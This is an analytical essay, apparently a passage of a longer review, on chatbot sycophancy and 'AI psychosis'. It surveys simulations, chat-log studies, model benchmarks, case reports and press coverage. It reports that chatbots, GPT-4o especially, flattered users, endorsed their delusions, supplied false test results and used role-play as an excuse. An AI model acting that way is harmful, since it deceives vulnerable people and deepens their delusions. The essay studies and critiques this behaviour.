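This can fairly be called a safety failure. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and Torres and Brooks were not trying to misuse the chatbot. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch.

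OpenAI had also passed up an earlier chance to help heavy users. It had worked with MIT researchers to follow 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though heavy use may be a result of loneliness as well as a cause. Voice mode made no difference, which is some evidence against the theory that voice made Gavalas's delusion worse. The safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI didn't pursue the idea for months. The company announced break reminders in August, after Brooks had recovered.

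### Sycophancy and the rival explanations

The release history shows why GPT-4o flattered people, but it is harder to tell whether the flattery caused the delusions. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to study this question in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. A simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, she states an opinion and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks the evidence at random, while a sycophantic one reports or invents whatever best supports the opinion she just stated.

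The user is perfectly rational but believes the chatbot is impartial. She updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying her odds by how much more likely each piece of evidence would be under one claim than the other. In the simulation that ratio is 1.5. If she has heard 12 more pieces of evidence for the false claim than against it, her odds that it is true are 1.5 to the twelfth power, or about 130 to 1, a certainty of more than 99 percent.

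With an impartial chatbot, the simulated user almost never spiraled within 100 rounds. She spiraled significantly more often when just one reply in ten was sycophantic, and about half the time when every reply was. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Warning the user about sycophancy had a similar effect. The simulation shows that sycophancy can be enough to cause a spiral, but not how often this happens to people, who have other sources of evidence, as Brooks did when he escaped by asking another chatbot.

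Chat logs are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm, some of whom had appeared in press stories. The researchers found signs of sycophancy in more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages. But they had no logs from unharmed users, who may have received just as much flattery.

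Role-play explains why ChatGPT defended Brooks's theory for three weeks despite his doubts. A chatbot that merely agreed with the latest message would have dropped the theory when he first doubted it. The psychologist Todd Essig had suggested to Hill in June that users may not realize when a chatbot has started role-playing. Researchers have found role-play used as an excuse in the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Qwen model reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but was "alive" within the narrative. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok sometimes noted that a user appeared to be role-playing but never checked. Role-play and sycophancy are hard to separate here, since treating a sincere person as a co-author is also a way of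 going along with them.

Conversation length also matters, but its effect varies by model. A researcher working with Nicholls played a depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation, and saved the 116-turn conversation with a version of GPT-5. The team then gave five models none of it, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by the same test messages. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full conversation, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more when they had the history.

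In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 30 percent of the time when it saw short excerpts, and 41 percent of the time when it saw 350 more messages. This does not necessarily contradict the result for GPT-5.2, because the comparisons have different baselines. Nicholls and colleagues began with no history, while DelusionEval's short excerpts already ran to as many as 20 messages. Perhaps a little history helps a model recognize that someone is ill, while a lot of it weakens the safeguards. The extra messages also increased delusional content in GPT-5.4 without clearly affecting sycophancy, so length seems to be a separate risk.

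Nicholls and colleagues also scored praise separately from acceptance of the delusion, and found that praise was not consistently associated with risk. The original 2024 version of GPT-4o flattered the user only mildly but readily accepted what he said. Both behaviors count as sycophancy, broadly defined, but agreement seems to be the more dangerous one, so a company could remove the compliments and leave most of the problem in place.

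Researchers know least about the role of memory. OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. DelusionEval does not use memory, which Toner considered important in Brooks's case.

Vulnerability must be part of the explanation, because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT and few became delusional. Torres was taking ketamine after a breakup. Brooks was using cannabis and losing sleep, and clinicians disagreed about whether he had been psychotic. Yet his friend Louis, who was following the supposed discovery, was also drawn in and admitted to being a little jealous. This suggests the story was persuasive even to someone who was not up all night with the chatbot.

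On this evidence, sycophancy probably set the initial direction of both conversations, and the growing storyline then made them hard to leave. Neither man's transcript can show how a less agreeable model would have responded to him.

### Newer models

In Vie McCoy's test of 38 models, which Hill reported in June 2025, GPT-4o affirmed claims suggesting psychosis, such as being a divine entity, 68 percent of the time. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in August 2025 and, as Nicholls and colleagues note, retired GPT-4o in 2026.

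In the ChatGPT app, Kirgis and colleagues found about three times as much harmful behavior from GPT-4o as from GPT-5, though GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. The accompanying goals included 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year, so there was still a commercial reason to make chatbots agreeable.

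DelusionEval offers the best comparison of later models because it uses real conversations from 18 people who reported harm. The researchers give a model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, have it write the next reply, and use another model to judge that reply. The table shows how often five models showed each of three behaviors.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Praised or affirmed the user | Discouraged self-harm |
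|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 88.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 73.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 82.8% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 76.6% | 37.4% |

GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion but still praised or affirmed the user in most replies, which again suggests that the two behaviors can occur separately. The percentages don't show how often either happens in everyday use, because Moore and colleagues chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had responded badly. They also can't be compared with McCoy's 68 percent, which came from different prompts. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work. All the companies have since released newer models.

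Refusing to endorse a delusion is only part of a good response. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 daily messages from a fictional man sliding into psychosis. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never recognized his decline. Two versions of GPT-5.1 did, but never advised him to step away from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that advice from the third day, which the researchers considered premature. Reacting so early may drive away people who are merely stressed or curious.

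### How the two reporters worked

Hill's reporting is stronger than Jargon's on what the chatbot did, because she had long transcripts, showed them to outside experts and reported tests of other models. Jargon had better evidence of what was happening outside the chat: a hospital diagnosis for Irwin and years of police reports on Soelberg. Hill relied on Torres and his mother for his psychiatric history.

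Both newspapers have a financial connection to OpenAI. The Times is suing the company for copyright infringement, as Hill disclosed in her articles on Torres and Brooks. News Corp, which owns the Journal, licenses content to OpenAI. These stories show no obvious sign that the lawsuit made the Times harsher or that the license made the Journal gentler. OpenAI's posts confirm much of what the Times reported about the April update, and the Journal published a detailed account of ChatGPT's part in Soelberg's delusions.

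| | Jargon | Hill |
|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Irwin, who survived; Soelberg and Gavalas, who died | Torres and Brooks, who both survived |
| Source material | Irwin's chats from May 1; Soelberg's videos and police reports; Gavalas's transcripts and his father's complaint | A week of Torres's chats; Brooks's full chat history; interviews with OpenAI employees |
| Experts | A former OpenAI adviser on sycophancy; research on voice chatbots | Psychologists, AI researchers and a mathematician, several of whom read parts of the transcripts |
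| Tests | None in the three case reports; colleagues searched 96,000 public chats | McCoy's test of 38 models; Claude and Gemini continuing Brooks's chat |

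## What the evidence supports and whether the label fits

By late 2026, the evidence on AI psychosis included newspaper counts, psychiatrists' reports, a statistic from OpenAI and two searches of patient records. This evidence supports the claim that chatbots can reinforce delusions in people who are already ill or becoming ill. It is much weaker on whether chatbots make healthy people psychotic, because researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

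### Counts from reporters and clinicians

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. Not all of these were cases of AI psychosis. The death the article describes in most detail, that of the California teenager Adam Raine, was a suicide with no reported delusions. The count is a minimum, since there were presumably crises the reporters never heard about, and it can't show how common such crises are.

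A month later, Schechner and Jargon asked psychiatrists what they were seeing. The Journal's headline overstated the link by saying that doctors had "linked" chatbots to psychosis, while the article's first sentence correctly said only that chatbot use "might be linked" to it. The psychiatrists warned against saying that chatbots cause psychosis, but they expected research to show that long conversations are a risk factor for some people, much as drug use is.

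Keith Sakata told the Journal that he had treated 12 hospitalized patients with AI-induced psychosis and three more in an outpatient clinic. As their doctor, he knew these patients in a way a reporter could not. But hospital psychiatrists see people because they are ill, and by 2025 many of those people would have been using ChatGPT regardless of what caused their illness. Readers can't tell whether 12 is a lot without knowing how many of his other patients used chatbots just as heavily.

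The Times surveyed more than 100 clinicians for *How Bad Are A.I. Delusions?*, which Valentino-DeVries and Hill published in January 2026. The survey has a similar problem on a larger scale, because clinicians who had seen a case were probably more likely to respond.

Clinicians' impressions also differ from place to place. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, said in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* that the press coverage led him to expect a wave of patients, which never came. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville noticed a rise in patients with AI-related delusions and began a study, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). These impressions could both be accurate, because the Vanderbilt study found 28 cases in more than three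 years, few enough that a busy clinician elsewhere might see none.

### Case reports

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, published one of the first detailed medical accounts. Their patient, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania, came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. Her chat logs include a warning from GPT-4o that it could never replace him, followed by replies that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Pierre and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had helped form the delusion, unlike a television that a patient merely believes is sending messages.

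They also listed other possible causes. The patient had depression and anxiety, took a prescription stimulant, was short of sleep after a long shift and described herself as prone to "magical thinking". OpenAI pointed to several of these when the Journal asked about the case.

After she left the hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. Three months later, after losing sleep again, she had a second psychotic episode. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions arose largely without its encouragement. This second episode is the best evidence in the report against blaming the chatbot, because it suggests the stimulant and the lack of sleep might have been enough to cause psychosis. It doesn't establish what caused the first episode, which may have left her more vulnerable to another.

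A newer case has fewer competing explanations. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no drug use and no personal or family history of mental illness. He used ChatGPT intensely for eight weeks, at first for his master's thesis, and developed severe mania. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. Seven months after leaving the hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

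This is fairly good evidence that a chatbot can contribute to a first episode in someone with no obvious risk factors. However, bipolar disorder often begins at about that age, and early mania can make a person type all night, so the heavy use may have been partly a symptom. Discussing the San Francisco patient, Columbia psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum similarly told Live Science that it may be hard to tell in a single case whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one that was already emerging. Another 2026 case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

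### OpenAI's 0.07 percent

In October 2025, OpenAI said that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that percentage equals about 560,000 people. Both the Journal and the Times printed that number. According to a later investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center, OpenAI had disclosed the number itself, but the company had published only the percentage.

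Many of the 560,000 users may have been ill before they used ChatGPT, so the figure is not a count of people it made ill. If 1 user in 300 has a psychotic illness, roughly the usual worldwide estimate for schizophrenia, that would be about 2.7 million users. If a fifth of them wrote something in a given week that revealed their illness, they would account for nearly the whole figure, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. To show that illness is more common among its users than it would otherwise be, OpenAI would have to compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots, or with the same users before they started.

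Some of the 560,000 may also not have been ill. OpenAI was looking for possible signs, and when a condition is rare, even a small error rate can greatly inflate the count. If its method wrongly flagged 1 healthy user in 2,000, that would add 400,000 people.

The figure could also be too low for the period that matters most here. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI analyzed the conversations after releasing GPT-5 in August, so the sample is weak evidence about May, when Irwin, Torres and Brooks were talking to GPT-4o. A weekly figure also leaves out everyone whose crisis fell in another week. The figure does show that a great many people who may be psychotic or manic talk to ChatGPT, which is a good reason to care how it answers them.

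### Patient records and a survey

Stronger studies are scarce. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots with simulated users.

Østergaard's group in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. By June 2025 there were 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health. The Journal cited that number in its December article on psychosis, but delusions were the main problem in only 11 of the 38. The other patients' problems included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. The group also found 32 patients whose chatbot use seemed constructive, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

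Clinicians had not routinely asked these patients about chatbots, so the search probably missed cases. It also could not show how the 38 patients would have done without a chatbot. Østergaard nevertheless argued, in Aarhus University's *New research*, that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This claim is narrower and better supported than the claim that chatbots endanger healthy users.

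The Vanderbilt study is larger. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental-health patients from December 2022 to April 2026. Among those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, they found 28 (0.013 percent of all the patients) whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use. AI can enter a delusion just because it is in the news and in daily life, as radio and television once did.

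Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots for ordinary purposes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. That seems plausible, but clinicians may also take a fuller history from a new patient and so record more chatbot use. Most of the patients with AI psychosis were not previously healthy, since 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before.

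Most of the cases, 24 of 28, appeared in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. This fits the theory that a sycophantic model did more harm, but ChatGPT was also gaining users quickly, and the study covers more months after the release than before it. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish causation. Their claim that their 0.013 percent "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07 percent is less careful. Their figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of all users in one week, so we could infer little from the comparison even if the figures were identical.

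*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed a non-clinical sample of 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 and used a screening questionnaire to identify those at elevated risk of psychosis. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 22 percent of the elevated-risk group used them several times a day, compared with 10 percent of the others. The elevated-risk group was also more likely to regard a chatbot as a friend or therapist.

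The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether heavy use raises the risk or people with early symptoms seek out chatbots. Both may be true. The questionnaire also put 28 percent of the sample at elevated risk, and most of them will probably never develop a psychotic disorder. The groups did not clearly differ in how many people had sessions longer than half an hour, but this may be weak evidence about very long conversations like Brooks's.

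### How later coverage handled cause

In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) coded 71 news articles about 36 cases and judged 29 of the headlines alarmist. Only four articles noted alternative explanations. Of the 61 articles coded for their evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and one on police or medical documents.

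Chung and colleagues had expected many articles to use causal language stronger than their evidence, but the press did better than that. Of 61 articles, 33 used "alleged", and only five said outright that a chatbot had "caused" the harm. Still, careful wording doesn't help readers much if the article never mentions another explanation.

These results are only partly about AI psychosis. Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 were about deaths by suicide and 12 were about psychiatric hospitalization. The abstract calls the 61 articles cases, but there were only 36 cases, so a death that several outlets covered counts several times.

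The articles also date from September 2025 to January 2026, so the review does not cover Jargon's first reports or Hill's. Those reports were better where Chung and colleagues found coverage lacking, since they mentioned other possible causes and the one on Soelberg drew on police reports.

### The dispute over the label

In a WIRED article in September 2025, Sakata defended "AI psychosis" as a useful shorthand, while other psychiatrists found it misleading. One reason to doubt the label is that many reported cases seem to involve delusions and little else. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues studied 17 cases from news articles published between April and June 2025. *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) reports that they saw clear signs of delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thoughts of the kind found in schizophrenia. News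 articles are thin evidence that those symptoms were absent, because a reporter may not notice or mention them.

"Psychosis" is a defensible term, since delusions alone can be enough for a person to lose contact with reality. But it leaves out mania, which appears often in the better-documented cases. Doctors diagnosed manic episodes in Irwin and in Østergaard's patient, and Pierre and colleagues thought their patient may have had one. Seven of the 28 Vanderbilt patients had bipolar disorder. The omission matters in practice because lack of sleep can be both a symptom of mania and a trigger for it, and chatbots are available all night.

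Torous raised a different objection, telling the Gazette that any case involving AI now gets the label, which obscures the cases in which a chatbot may really have caused psychosis. He, Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux proposed sorting cases by which of four roles the chatbot played. Bergson and colleagues applied this scheme to the Vanderbilt patients, one of whom fitted none of the roles.

| Role | What the chatbot does | Vanderbilt patients |
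|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them | 3 |
| Amplifier | Makes existing symptoms worse | 18 |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user over time, and may encourage risky acts | 0 |
| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | 6 |

Torous believes that true catalyst cases are very rare, and the Vanderbilt result fits that view. Its count of zero co-author cases is harder to accept, since newspapers have documented that role best. Clinicians' notes rarely reproduce whole conversations, so a reader can learn from them that a patient was already unwell but not how the patient and the chatbot built the story together.

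Irwin, who had no previous diagnosis, is a possible catalyst case, but his chat log starts too late to settle the question. Soelberg fits the amplifier role best, though even that is uncertain, because Torous reserves it for people with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, and the police reports on Soelberg mainly concern other problems. Soelberg's chatbot was also a co-author when it proposed the test with the printer, and an object when he decided that it had a soul. The roles help describe what happened, but they don't clearly separate the two cases.

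Brooks's case is harder still to classify, because two professionals disagreed about whether he had been psychotic. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, read hundreds of pages of his conversation for Hill and Freedman and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She pointed to his long hours, missed meals and sleep, and grandiose ideas. She also thought his cannabis use was significant, since cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble. His therapist told the reporters he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional.

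Vasan had the conversation from Brooks's worst weeks, but she was judging only from text. His therapist knew him in person but didn't begin seeing him until July, more than a month after the belief had collapsed.

Brooks's doubts also make "delusion" an awkward word for his belief. He kept asking for evidence, got false test results from ChatGPT, and gave up the belief soon after Gemini contradicted it. A sane person could be badly misled in this way. But being misled doesn't explain why he was barely sleeping or eating, so Vasan's reading remains plausible. "Delusional spiral" seems better than "AI psychosis" because it describes what happened in the conversation without diagnosing Brooks.

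### The moral-panic objection

Some critics think the coverage repeats old scares about new technology. The American Spectator's *A New Psychosis Consuming America* compares it with past alarms over the printing press, television and video games. The article argues that people with psychosis have always seized on whatever was at hand, and that chatbots are "accelerants, not instigators". Pierre and colleagues also take the possibility of a moral panic seriously. The 2025 commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* calls the phenomenon a contemporary form of familiar illness.

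The history is a fair warning, but the comparison with television is weak. Television doesn't answer a viewer who thinks it is sending him messages, whereas ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was right to be suspicious. The commentary itself accepts that this interactivity makes the potential harm greater.

Michael Halassa, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, praised the reporting but disliked its picture of chatbots as predators. In *AI Psychosis?*, he argues that chatbots amplify thoughts users already have. He adds that the coverage may itself spread the problem, as some people adopt the role of "AI victim" to make sense of their distress. This could well affect how people later describe their experiences, which is a good reason to be wary of accounts given after the summer of 2025. But it can't explain what ChatGPT wrote to Irwin or Brooks in May, when there had been hardly any coverage to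 imitate.

The lack of population studies doesn't show that the fear is baseless either. Chung and colleagues point out that rare and severe harms often come to light through case reports and public accounts before anyone does a formal study. A few dozen cases can justify asking patients about chatbots and testing models for sycophancy, which both take little effort, but they would be a poor basis for telling hundreds of millions of users that they are in danger.

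The *Spectator* distinguishes accelerants from instigators, but an accelerant can still do harm. If a chatbot turns a suspicion that might have passed into weeks of certainty, it has harmed the person, whether or not they were already ill. Vasan also called ChatGPT an "accelerant" for Brooks's delusion, and concluded that companies should interrupt excessively long conversations and tell users to get some sleep.
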